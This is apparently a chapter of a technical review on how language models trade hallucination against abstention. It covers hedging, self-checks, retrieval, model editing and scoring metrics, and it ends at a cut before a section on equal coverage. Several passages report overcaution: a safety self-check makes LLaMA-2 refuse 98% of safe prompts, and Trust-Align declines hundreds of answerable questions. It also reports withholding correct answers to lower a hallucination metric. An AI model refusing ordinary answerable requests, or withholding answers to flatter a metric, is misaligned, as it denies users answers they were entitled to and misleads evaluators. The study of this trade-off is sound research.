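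A shorter answer doesn't always contain fewer correct claims, because what a model adds beyond its knowledge is mostly false. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel show two biographies of the singer Liam Payne, from the pair of runs that differed most in accuracy. The control model's biography has 49 claims, about 10% of them correct, and includes an invented acting career. The biography from the model trained on invented terms has 12 claims, 83% of them correct. The shorter biography therefore has about ten correct claims and the longer one about five.

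That pair was an extreme case. Across all the runs, the median length of long factual answers changed by −3.2% to +0.7%, so shortening probably explains little of the small gain in accuracy. On the invented-term test, Gemma's replies grew by 42% to 49%, probably because it wrote more about the real term in each question. A user would notice the longer replies, but a test of accuracy alone wouldn't measure them.

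### Marking doubtful claims instead of cutting them

If the model in the example kept all 20 claims and hedged the ten doubtful ones, the reader would get all 16 correct claims. The unhedged claims would be 95% correct and the hedged ones 65%. Because the definition used here doesn't count a hedged guess as a hallucination, the expected number of hallucinations would fall from 4 to 0.5. A test that ignored the hedges would still show 80% accuracy.

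*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method called UNIT, which has two versions. Both first measure how certain the model is of each claim in the training answers. One version deletes the uncertain claims before fine-tuning, so the model learns to write answers without such claims. The other keeps the full answer and adds a reflection at the end that lists the uncertain parts.

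Compared with ordinary instruction tuning, adding reflections had no clear effect on truthfulness or on helpfulness, the measure closest to informativeness. Tests for a rise or a fall in each gave p-values between 0.26 and 0.75, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. These results are what one would expect if the main answer stays the same and only the ending is new, though they don't prove that nothing changed.

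The reflections are useful only if they pick out the right claims, and they barely did. Their balanced accuracy at separating true claims from false ones was 51% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Their balanced accuracy at matching the certainty scores used to build the training data was higher, reaching 72% in the best case. The model seems to have learned the labels moderately well, but the labels were a poor guide to the truth. Users would see a list of doubts at the end of every answer but learn little about which claims to check.

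*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) aims to add hedges without changing what a model claims. The researchers sample several answers to a question, estimate the model's confidence in each claim from how well the answers agree, and convert that estimate into a hedging phrase. They either add the phrase at the end or have a second model work it into the sentence, then fine-tune the original model on the hedged answers. Ideally, the tuned model makes the same claims as before, equally often, with hedges added, so its accuracy stays the same.

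*Alignment for Honesty* reports a similar result on trivia. The version that put a confidence phrase before its answers gave the right answer in 73.3% of replies, compared with 73.7% for the original model and 71.5% for the control. This count includes replies that expressed doubt but contained the right answer. The researchers didn't check whether the stated confidence matched how often the model was right.

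Without such training, a model's hedges are a poor guide to its errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones contained a hedge. A user who ignored every hedged answer would avoid about a quarter of the errors and lose a ninth of the right answers, but 40% of the remaining answers would be wrong. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, only slightly better than chance.

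Hedges were just as unreliable when a question left out something the model needed, such as which person or event it was about. When models answered such questions anyway, 52% of their answers were wrong, yet they hedged these wrong answers about as often as wrong answers to complete questions. The model first stated its assumption or pointed out what was missing in only 27 of 471 cases. Stating the assumption would take one sentence and let the user correct it.

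*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that people differ widely in how much doubt they hear in the same hedging phrase. If a model writes "probably" for claims that are right 65% of the time, a reader who takes the word to mean 90% will trust too many of them, and one who takes it to mean 50% will discard claims worth keeping. The model would get the same score on an accuracy test in both cases.

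## Self-checks, clarifying questions, retrieval and model editing

A hedged answer leaves the user to find out whether it is right. A developer can instead have the model check its draft, ask the user for a missing detail or look the fact up, or can edit the model's weights to store the fact. When these methods work, they are better than abstaining because they turn a doubtful answer into a sound one. But a check can reject right answers, a question can waste the user's time, and retrieved pages can lead a model to answer when it should abstain. Editing the weights can damage the model's knowledge of other facts.

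### Checks for safety

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* cites *The Art of Defending* (Varshney, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that self-checks make models too cautious about questions they can answer. But that study tested unsafe requests, not facts the models didn't know. The researchers gave three chat models 5,300 unsafe prompts and 5,478 safe ones, which were ordinary instructions such as explaining photosynthesis. One self-check asked the model whether the prompt was safe to answer, and the other asked whether the model's own reply was harmful. The table gives percentages for the 7B version of each model.

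| Model | Safe prompts refused, no check | Prompt check | Reply check | Harmful replies to unsafe prompts, no check | Prompt check | Reply check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-chat | 0.4 | 98.3 | 31.5 | 21.0 | 0.3 | 11.2 |
| Vicuna | 8.5 | 36.9 | 63.8 | 38.9 | 27.3 | 11.6 |
| Orca-2 | 1.2 | 61.2 | 43.8 | 45.2 | 12.5 | 21.6 |

LLaMA judged nearly every prompt unsafe, so its verdicts barely distinguished safe prompts from unsafe ones. With a few worked examples of safe and unsafe prompts instead of a check, LLaMA gave harmful replies to 3.5% of unsafe prompts and refused 1.5% of safe ones. Both rates were lower than when it checked its replies, so safety didn't require losing so many replies.

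These are safety refusals, which are a poor guide to how a model would judge its own facts. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions that the accompanying image couldn't settle. Telling the models to decline when the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points, while telling them to refuse harmful requests and answer safe ones as usual changed refusals by between −2 and +13 points. The models responded quite differently to the two kinds of instruction, but the experiment doesn't measure over-abstention because all the questions were unanswerable.

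Later work on safety checks suggests that their side effects depend heavily on their design. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a check called Self-Exam lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points in ten comparisons on general benchmarks, while Self-Defend lowered it by more than 30 points in several. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), methods that insert safety reminders or pauses for reflection into a model's written reasoning also made models safer on harmful prompts but less helpful on harmless ones, most clearly in Olmo-3-7B-Think.

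### Checks for factual errors

A check on facts is useful only if the model confirms its right answers more often than its wrong ones. In one experiment in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model judged whether one statement follows from another, then confirmed 54.7% of its right answers and 33.9% of its wrong ones. If a developer withheld every answer the model didn't confirm, a system that gave 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones would withhold about 27 of the right answers and 26 of the wrong ones.

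Self-checks are probably more dependable on trivia. On TriviaQA, the strength of the verdict correlated at 0.60 with the model's stated confidence, compared with 0.09 on the inference task. These correlations measure whether two of the model's own signals agree, though, and both could be wrong.

A self-check also has to beat signals that take less computation. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares asking a model whether its answer is correct with using the probability the model gave that answer, which needs no second pass. The self-check was clearly better for Phi-2 and the Qwen models on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, several models did worse with the self-check, and for some smaller models the result depended on how the researchers worded it.

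*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) counts the correct answers lost when checks make a model abstain. One check samples several answers to a question and abstains when they disagree. The paper's own method, VeriFY, trains the model to check itself. The model answers, writes a related question that probes the answer, answers that question separately, and then answers the original again. If its two answers to the original are inconsistent, it abstains. The table gives percentages of all TriviaQA questions. "Lost" means questions that the original model answered correctly and the new system declined.

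| Model | Original: right | Wrong | Agreement check: right | Wrong | Lost | VeriFY: right | Wrong | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 | 22.0 | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 74.3 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 | 14.8 | 58.4 | 2.1 | 21.5 | 75.0 | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.5 | 21.4 | 32.1 | 1.7 | 31.4 | 62.3 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 | 40.5 | 14.8 | 1.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 | 13.7 | 8.3 |

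The agreement check removed about 6% of Gemma's right answers and 73% of Qwen's. Qwen lost so many mainly because the system abstained so often, rather than because it failed to tell right answers from wrong ones. The check cut the share of questions Qwen answered from 96.0% to 16.5%, a drop of 79.5 points. Wrong answers accounted for only 40.5 points, so even if the system had withheld all of those first, that many abstentions would have removed 39 points of right answers, compared with the 40.7 the check removed. A looser standard of agreement would presumably have kept many more right answers, but also some wrong ones.

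VeriFY lost far fewer right answers than the agreement check in the two Llama models and Qwen, partly because it abstained much less. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced wrong answers by 4.7 points and right answers by 4.9. In Gemma, it reduced wrong answers by 12.3 points and right answers by only 2.7. The experiment has no control model, so some of these losses may come from fine-tuning rather than the checking.

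### Asking the user

A clarifying question costs a turn of conversation whether or not it was needed. Let $a$ be the share of requests that really are unclear, $h$ the share of those the model asks about, and $f$ the share of clear requests it also asks about. Per 100 requests, the model adds

$$100\,[\,a h + (1-a) f\,]$$

turns. Suppose 10% of requests are unclear and a model asks about 80% of them, but also about 10% of the clear ones. It will ask eight useful questions and nine needless ones. Even a fairly selective model can therefore waste more turns than it puts to use, simply because most requests are clear.

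*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) proposes measuring this by the average number of clarifying turns, the total tokens, and the share of questions that match no real ambiguity in the request. It also records how often a model is still asking questions at the turn limit, when the test has to force an answer.

On simple factual questions, current models seem more likely to ask too few clarifying questions than too many. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which used 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones, reports that models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask about it. This fits the earlier finding that models seldom state an assumption or point out what is missing.

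In longer conversations, models can both answer too soon and ask too many questions. In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), most models chose correctly between asking and answering more than 70% of the time overall, but accuracy fell sharply on the second turn and further on the third. Most became too ready to answer as the conversation went on. With simulated "refusal"-type users, who presumably withhold the missing detail, models instead kept asking. A model needs some way to stop asking at that point, such as answering under a stated assumption.

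### Retrieval when the missing fact is new

Retrieval gives a model facts it never learned, so it should reduce both errors and abstentions. But no collection of documents is complete, so the model still has to recognize when it lacks the answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with the video game *Minecraft*, whose makers regularly add new items and creatures.

The researchers built a searchable collection from the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. They wrote 700 questions that these pages answer and 300 about things the wiki documented only later. Each question opens with a short scene from the game. One question is how many armour points copper horse armour gives a horse. The answer is four, but the pages in the collection list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour.

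When information is missing, a model can wrongly invent an answer or deny the question's premise. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B invented an answer of eight points for copper horse armour. With retrieved pages, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognized item and so gave zero points, then offered the figure for golden armour. Steering towards abstention also produced this kind of premise denial. To abstain correctly, a model must admit that the information is missing.

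The team tested 27 models. Thirteen could run with or without written reasoning ("thinking"), which made 40 configurations. Each configuration ran without retrieval, with one retrieval round that fetched five passages, and with up to two further rounds if the model judged the passages insufficient. The table gives average percentages. The "answered" column is what remains after the first two columns.

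| Retrieval | Unanswerable: abstained | Denied the premise | Answered | Answerable: attempted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 32.4 | 50.5 | 90.6 | 24.3 |
| One round | 56.4 | 13.8 | 29.8 | 97.3 | 68.5 |
| Up to three rounds | 46.4 | 17.5 | 36.1 | 97.9 | 69.3 |

One round of retrieval raised correct abstention significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations and lowered it significantly in none. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions, so they hadn't simply become more cautious. Probably the passages make the gap visible, since a list of horse armours without copper is a strong hint that something is missing. (The attempt rates are slightly generous, because the researchers count denying the premise of an answerable question as an attempt.)

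Letting the models search again significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 configurations and raised it in none. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by only 0.8 points, while correct abstentions fell by 10 points. If a developer values a right answer and a correct abstention equally, further searching improves overall results only when fewer than about 7% of questions are unanswerable.

Searching again can mislead a model. After one round of searching, GPT-OSS 120B correctly said it had no information about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After more searching, it found the page on Magma Cubes, decided the two were the same, and described the wrong creature. Longer context seems to be part of the problem even without new searches. Across 11 models, correct abstention averaged 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten from a single search, and 44.9% with repeated searching.

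A better search tool didn't help models abstain either. Across 12 models, rewriting the query and re-ranking the results raised accuracy from 70.1% to 71.4% but lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 49.8%. Correct abstention fell in all 12 models, though few of the differences within individual models were statistically significant. Passages that match a question more closely may look more like an answer even when they don't contain one.

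The distinction between abstaining and denying the premise matters most for models that think before replying. Without retrieval, thinking significantly lowered correct abstention in eight of the 13 models and raised it in none. It turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and 51 denials into abstentions. When Thakur and colleagues counted denials as abstentions, their findings about retrieval held, but their findings about thinking changed.

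### Why another study found the opposite

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that search makes models abstain less. They tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and allowed up to ten searches per question. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

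Most of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose correct abstention fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. The set-up also allowed ten searches, which makes it closer to Thakur's repeated searching than to a single round.

The questions differ too. Xie and colleagues asked about future events, false premises and requests with missing details, such as the capital of "Georgia" without saying whether the country or the US state. A search will find many pages about both places but can't settle which one the user meant. For unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the documents the models retrieved suggested that the question had no answer. Models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when they found only such documents, but 16% to 20% of the time when they found only documents that seemed to support an answer. The two kinds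 of search results came from different questions, so this comparison doesn't cleanly test whether the documents caused the difference. Still, the documents retrieved could plausibly explain why search weakens abstention on some questions and strengthens it on others.

Models also used more resources per correct response when they could search. The researchers counted each token a model wrote as one, each token it read as a quarter and each search as 500, then divided the total by the number of correct responses. The result doubled on average, from 382 to 765. With o4-mini, accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, but correct abstention kept falling and resource use per correct response kept rising.

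When models were asked to judge whether a question was answerable before replying, they regained much of their abstention. Across six models, correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 61.5%, while accuracy fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. The average cost per correct response fell from 733 to 664, mostly because more responses were correct. GPT-4o-mini lost more accuracy than the other models, dropping 6.1 points.

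Retrieval can also affect how models respond to harmful requests. When Varshney and colleagues added web search results to LLaMA's prompt, harmful replies to unsafe prompts rose from 21.0% to 28.9%. They used each unsafe question as the search query, so many of the results were unsafe too. The rates for Vicuna and Orca hardly changed, but both models already gave many harmful replies without the results.

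### Answering only from the documents

Developers often tell a model to use only the retrieved documents so that it won't invent facts, but this also stops it from using what it actually knows. Thakur's team tested such an instruction on part of their benchmark, giving nine model configurations one passage per question. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With the team's usual prompt, which lets models use what they already know, they declined only 5% to 19% of the answerable questions. The passage contained the answer to only 46% of the answerable questions, so a model that followed the instruction had to decline many of the rest.

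Trust-Align builds a similar rule into the weights, using preference training to make two Qwen2.5 models answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise abstain. With one round of retrieval, Thakur and colleagues tested both models and Abstain-R1, the model trained by reinforcement learning to say what information is missing.

| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy |
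|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (original) | 35.7% | not given | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (original) | 57.0% | not given | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Abstain-R1 3B, own prompt | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | not given |

Trust-Align 3B declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. Other models averaged 65.7% accuracy on those 395, close to their 68.5% on all 700, so the declined questions weren't especially hard. But many of those models are much larger, so the original Qwen2.5-3B's score of 43.2% on the same questions is a better measure of how many right answers were lost through training. By that measure, Trust-Align withheld the equivalent of about 171 right answers, half of what its original model got right. Declining 395 questions at random would have withheld about 194, so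 Trust-Align was only slightly better than chance at choosing which questions to decline.

The rule about documents doesn't explain most of these declines. The search returned the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, which leaves only 63 without it. Even if Trust-Align 3B declined all 63, it declined at least 332 others for which the search had returned the right passage.

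The training also seems to have made the remaining answers slightly worse. The paper reports that both Trust-Align models are about as accurate as their originals on the questions they attempt, but the originals attempted different questions. The original 3B model's accuracy works out at about 57% on the 305 questions that Trust-Align 3B attempted, compared with 52% for Trust-Align 3B. The corresponding figures for the 7B models are about 65% and 57%. Declining to answer still accounts for about 24 of the 26 points of accuracy that the 3B model lost.

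Abstain-R1's prompt alone raised correct abstention in the untrained Qwen2.5-3B from 35.7% to 75.7%. Training then added 12 points and reduced attempts to answer by only 2.8 points, which is a good trade. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for abstention moves models along the existing trade-off, not beyond it. That fairly describes the finished systems, but Abstain-R1's training looks better when the baseline is the untrained model with the same prompt.

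Neither method was designed for this test. Trust-Align trains models to ignore their own knowledge, which the benchmark allows them to use, and Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved documents. The results show how these models behave under rules that differ from those they were trained on.

### Editing a fact in the weights

A developer can also change what the model stores. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* divides editing methods into those that keep new facts in an external memory and supply them in the prompt, those that add small trainable parts to the model, and those that alter its original weights. Altering the original weights carries the most obvious risk of damaging other facts the model has learned.

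Meng, Bau and colleagues developed a well-known method of this kind, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one weight matrix $W$ as a lookup table. A vector $\mathbf{k}$ representing a subject goes in, and a vector $W\mathbf{k}$ carrying facts about the subject comes out. To make the subject $\mathbf{k}_*$ produce a new output $\mathbf{v}_*$, the method sets

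$$W' = W + \frac{(\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*)\,\mathbf{u}^\top}{\mathbf{u}^\top \mathbf{k}_*}, \qquad \mathbf{u} = C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*,$$

where $C$ records how input vectors vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $\mathbf{k}_*$ gives exactly $\mathbf{v}_*$. For any other subject $\mathbf{k}$, the output changes by

$$W'\mathbf{k} - W\mathbf{k} = \frac{\mathbf{u}^\top \mathbf{k}}{\mathbf{u}^\top \mathbf{k}_*}\,(\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*).$$

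This is zero only if $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{k}$ are perpendicular. If the fraction is 0.1, the other subject's output moves by a tenth of the intended change, which may do no harm. But after 1,000 edits of similar size in unrelated directions, the shifts would add up to about $0.1 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or three times the intended change from a single edit. The same matrix also helps the model with grammar and reasoning, so the edits may damage those too. Gu, Xu and colleagues found such damage in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024).

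One remedy that follows from the formula is to restrict each update to directions that leave a large sample of stored facts unchanged. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this, and it withstood thousands of edits much better than earlier methods. The method protects only the sampled facts and anything that resembles them.

Reported success rates for model editing may be too high. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that many tests fed the model parts of the correct answer as it replied. When models had to write the whole answer themselves, the success rate was 38.5%, compared with around 96% in earlier reports. The methods also failed badly after 1,000 successive edits.

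An edit can also change too little. If a developer replaces the name of a country's president, the model's answer about the president's spouse should change too, but nothing in the formula ensures this. The developer would have to find such consequences and edit each one separately.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Ordinary fine-tuning can add facts too, but it may teach the model to guess. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues sorted factual questions by how reliably a PaLM 2 model already answered them, then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

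The model learned examples containing unknown facts much more slowly than examples containing facts it already knew. As it learned the unknown facts, it gave more wrong answers to other questions it had previously been able to answer. This is likely because each unknown example rewards the model for stating something its existing knowledge doesn't support, and the model then does the same on other questions. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts. Zhu and colleagues worried that facts learned during tuning would make "I don't know" labels out of date. Gekhman's results suggest that learning such facts can also make the model less accurate on what it already knew.

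Results from 2025 fit this account but don't test it directly. The control model in the GRAIT experiments, which was trained on correct answers whether or not it knew them, also answered fewer questions correctly on Natural Questions. But the experiments had no second control trained only on known facts, so the drop could come from other effects of fine-tuning.

Altinisik and colleagues also worried that VeriFY would teach the model false facts, because its training examples include the model's own wrong first answers, which it then rejects. They compared training on the full examples with training that left the wrong answers out of the target. Training on the full examples lowered right answers in all six models, by 1.2 to 5.1 points. It raised wrong answers only in the two Llama models, by 0.3 and 2.5 points, and lowered them in the other four. In most of the models, then, the false statements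 seem to have increased abstention, with little sign that the models learned them as facts.

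## Measuring how many correct answers are lost

Developers of the methods above usually report how far a hallucination rate fell. That rate doesn't measure how many correct answers are lost. Under one widely used definition, it falls when a model starts withholding correct answers, even if the model makes as many errors as before.

### How withholding answers lowers a hallucination rate

The definition comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no documents or tools, and the prompt tells them that it is better to abstain than to answer wrongly. A grading model sorts the replies into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and abstained ($a$). Three measures follow:

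$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. If the model declines a question it used to get right, the denominator grows and the rate falls. Giving a vague answer to such a question has the same effect, because partially correct answers (such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8) also count in the denominator.

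Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, has since revised the questions. In the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest index, 67. The difference between the two is the share of questions it gets wrong, about 12%, which leaves 9% declined or partly right. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. If it began declining 40 of every 79 questions it now gets right, its accuracy would fall to 39% and it would make just as many errors, but its hallucination rate would drop to 12/61, or about 20%.

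Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, is third with 8%. Argon scored 50 points on the Intelligence Index, a broad measure of ability (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and LFM3-1.7B scored 6 (Artificial Analysis, *Liquid AI*). In an earlier version of the hallucination table, Artificial Analysis ranked another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with a rate of 1%.

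Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports that LFM3-1.7B answered 7.07% of the benchmark's public questions correctly and had an index of 0.50. These figures imply that it answered about 6.6% incorrectly and attempted only about 14%, not counting partially correct answers. Its accuracy was the lowest of the six small models that Liquid AI compared.

The table includes these figures, along with those for another model from that comparison and the two OpenAI models whose SimpleQA results were given earlier. All figures except the index are percentages, and the last three columns are calculated using the benchmark's formulas or simple division. Only rows with the same question set are directly comparable.

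| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Omniscience v1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57 | 13 | 67 |
| LFM3-1.7B | Omniscience, public | 7.1 | 6.6 | 86.4 | 7 | 48 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Omniscience, public | 15.7 | 72.8 | 11.5 | 86 | 82 | −57 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22 | 26 | 52 | 33 | 54 | −4 |
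| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24 | 75 | 1 | 99 | 76 | −51 |

Fable's hallucination rate is about eight times LFM3's, yet an answer from Fable is far less likely to be wrong. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know what share of the answers a model gives are wrong. The two measures also ranked models differently in the 2025 results. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus, but about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 46% of Opus's.

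None of these columns measures over-abstention. The published figures would be the same whether LFM3 would have got none of its declined questions right or one in 20. At one in 20, it would be withholding about 4.3 points of correct answers, more than a third of all the correct answers it could give.

Liquid AI trained an earlier model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, with a stage of reinforcement learning meant to encourage it to abstain without losing existing knowledge. The model's accuracy of 8.67% doesn't show whether this worked unless it is compared with the model's accuracy just before that stage.

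The index does fall when a model declines questions it could have answered correctly. In the hypothetical case where Fable declines half of what it knows, its index would drop from 67 to 27. But a model that declines everything scores 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models tested in 2025. Jackson and colleagues considered this a rare problem because the most cautious of those models still attempted 42% of the questions. LFM3 attempts about a third as many, and its index is close to the 0 it would get by never answering.

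A score that combines accuracy with the hallucination rate can go wrong in a different way, by falling when a model gives more correct answers. In the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and non-hallucination (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. If the company adds the raw percentages, Fable gets about 10.04 points from the two. Now suppose it correctly answers one more question in every hundred, with no new errors. Its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, to 12/20 or 60%, and the total falls to 10.00. The drop is tiny, but the total should have risen, because the model has only become more useful.

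### Accuracy and the incentive to guess

Most benchmarks report only accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why models still invent answers. They imagine two models that are identical except that Model A always admits when it is unsure, while Model B guesses. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", Model B will score higher because some of its guesses will be right. Developers who train for high scores will therefore tend to produce models like Model B. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for a researcher's birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew.

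The paper concludes that the main benchmarks should score abstention differently, because adding a few hallucination tests won't help while those benchmarks still reward guessing. On SimpleQA, for example, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two points in accuracy, even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

Accuracy ignores errors, which is a good objection to ranking different models by it. This matters less when a developer tests the same model before and after abstention training, because the fall in accuracy then measures the number of right answers lost, minus any gained. It doesn't show whether the model now declines those questions or gets them wrong, or what the training improved.

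### The price of an error in the Truthful Helpfulness Score

Zhu and colleagues wanted a single number that covers both the loss and the benefit. For their Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS), they plot each model as a point, with its share of right answers on one axis and its share of wrong answers on the other. Let the original model be at $(R_0, W_0)$ and the trained model at $(R, W)$. The score is the cross product of the two vectors, divided by the value it would have for a model that gets everything right:

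$$\text{THS} = \frac{R\,W_0 - W R_0}{1\cdot W_0 - 0\cdot R_0} = R - W\,\frac{R_0}{W_0}.$$

In other words, it is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with each wrong answer multiplied by the original model's ratio of right to wrong. For CRaFT, the filtered version of refusal-aware tuning, LLaMA3's score on MMLU is

$$53.3 - 9.6 \times \frac{66.8}{33.1} \approx 34.$$

The subtracted term is the percentage of replies the original model would still get right if it declined questions at random until its error rate matched the trained model's. For CRaFT, which gets 9.6% wrong, the term is about 19.4%. CRaFT gets 53.3% right, which is 34 points more. The original model scores 0 on this measure, and so does any amount of random declining, including declining everything.

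The score works well as a test of whether a method beats random declining. When it is used to rank methods against each other, it also gives errors a weight relative to right answers, and that weight depends on how good the original model was. For LLaMA3, one error counts as much as about two right answers on MMLU and about 4.1 on the science questions of ARC-c. On Natural Questions, where the original model was right 40.3% of the time and wrong 59.7%, an error counts as much as only about 0.7 right answers. There is no reason to think that a wrong answer to a science question does six times as much harm to a user as a wrong answer to one of the Google queries in Natural Questions.

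The penalty chosen for wrong answers can determine which method scores higher. On MMLU, CRaFT removed 12.0 points of wrong answers compared with the plain method but lost 10.6 points of right ones, so it is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.88 times the credit for a right one. With the MMLU penalty, CRaFT leads by 13.6 points. With a penalty equal to the credit, as in the Omniscience index, it leads by 1.4, and with the Natural Questions penalty the plain method would lead by 2.5. A developer would do better to choose a penalty that fits the product and apply it to every test.

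A high penalty for wrong answers also magnifies small differences in error rates. Zhu and colleagues ran CRaFT with four different amounts of rehearsal training, the brief fine-tuning that precedes the main run. The share of right answers on MMLU stayed between 53.3% and 55.8%, and the share of wrong ones between 9.6% and 13.6%, but the score ranged from 27.7 to 34.0. The main results use the setting with the highest score. All four settings still scored higher than the plain method, which scored 20.4.

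A negative score can result from extra errors alone. Zhu and colleagues interpret one as a sign of severe over-refusal, but their control model for LLaMA3 scored −1.3 on ARC-c even though it answered every question, because it made slightly more errors than the original.

The score also depends on which model supplies $R_0$ and $W_0$. On Natural Questions, the plain method scored −0.1 against the original LLaMA3, which makes it look no better than declining at random. Against the control model, which got 21.0% right and 48.5% wrong, it would score about +6.1. The "I don't know" examples helped the model choose what to decline, but the harm from ordinary fine-tuning cancelled the benefit.

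### Following each question from before to after

The most direct way to find lost answers is to compare a model's answers to each question before and after training. *Alignment for Honesty* introduced this comparison, and Zhu and colleagues apply it to two hypothetical models. Before training, each model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 50 incorrectly. The table shows what happens to each group of questions after training.

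| Model | Were right: still right | Now wrong | Now declined | Were wrong: now right | Still wrong | Now declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Second | 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 40 |

Both models give 30 right answers, but the first makes 20 errors and the second makes 15, so the Truthful Helpfulness Score ranks the second higher, by 15 points to 10. However, the second declines 30% of the questions the original model got right, while the first declines 20%. The second model over-abstains more but makes up for it by learning five new answers.

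Zhu and colleagues use this example to criticise measures that rank the first model higher, including the honesty score in *Alignment for Honesty*. The criticism is fair if the aim is to pick the better model overall. For a developer who wants to know how many correct answers are lost to abstention, the 20% and 30% are more informative than any combined score. The "now wrong" column is also useful because it separates correct answers lost to new errors from those lost because the model declined to answer.

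When a trained model declines a question it used to answer correctly, it may be over-abstaining, or it may have forgotten the answer during training. A tester can distinguish the two by making the model answer the questions it declined. Che and colleagues tested collapsed models this way, and nearly all the forced answers were right, so the knowledge was still there. If most had been wrong, the knowledge would have been lost, and making the model less cautious would only have produced more errors.

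Some of the lost right answers may have been lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so there is about one lucky right answer for every three wrong guesses. If all of LLaMA3's 33.1% wrong answers on MMLU were blind guesses, about 11 points of its right answers would have been luck. CRaFT's total loss of right answers was 13.5 points. The 11 is only a rough figure, because models don't guess blindly on every question they get wrong, but a good part of that loss may be guesses that a cautious model should decline to make.

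Lucky guesses are much rarer on open-ended questions. Asking each question several times helps in either format, because a model that knows an answer will usually repeat it. But a strict cut-off misses some of the loss. Cheng and colleagues counted only questions that the model got right ten times out of ten, which left out questions it would have got right nine times in ten.

### Comparing models at equal coverage

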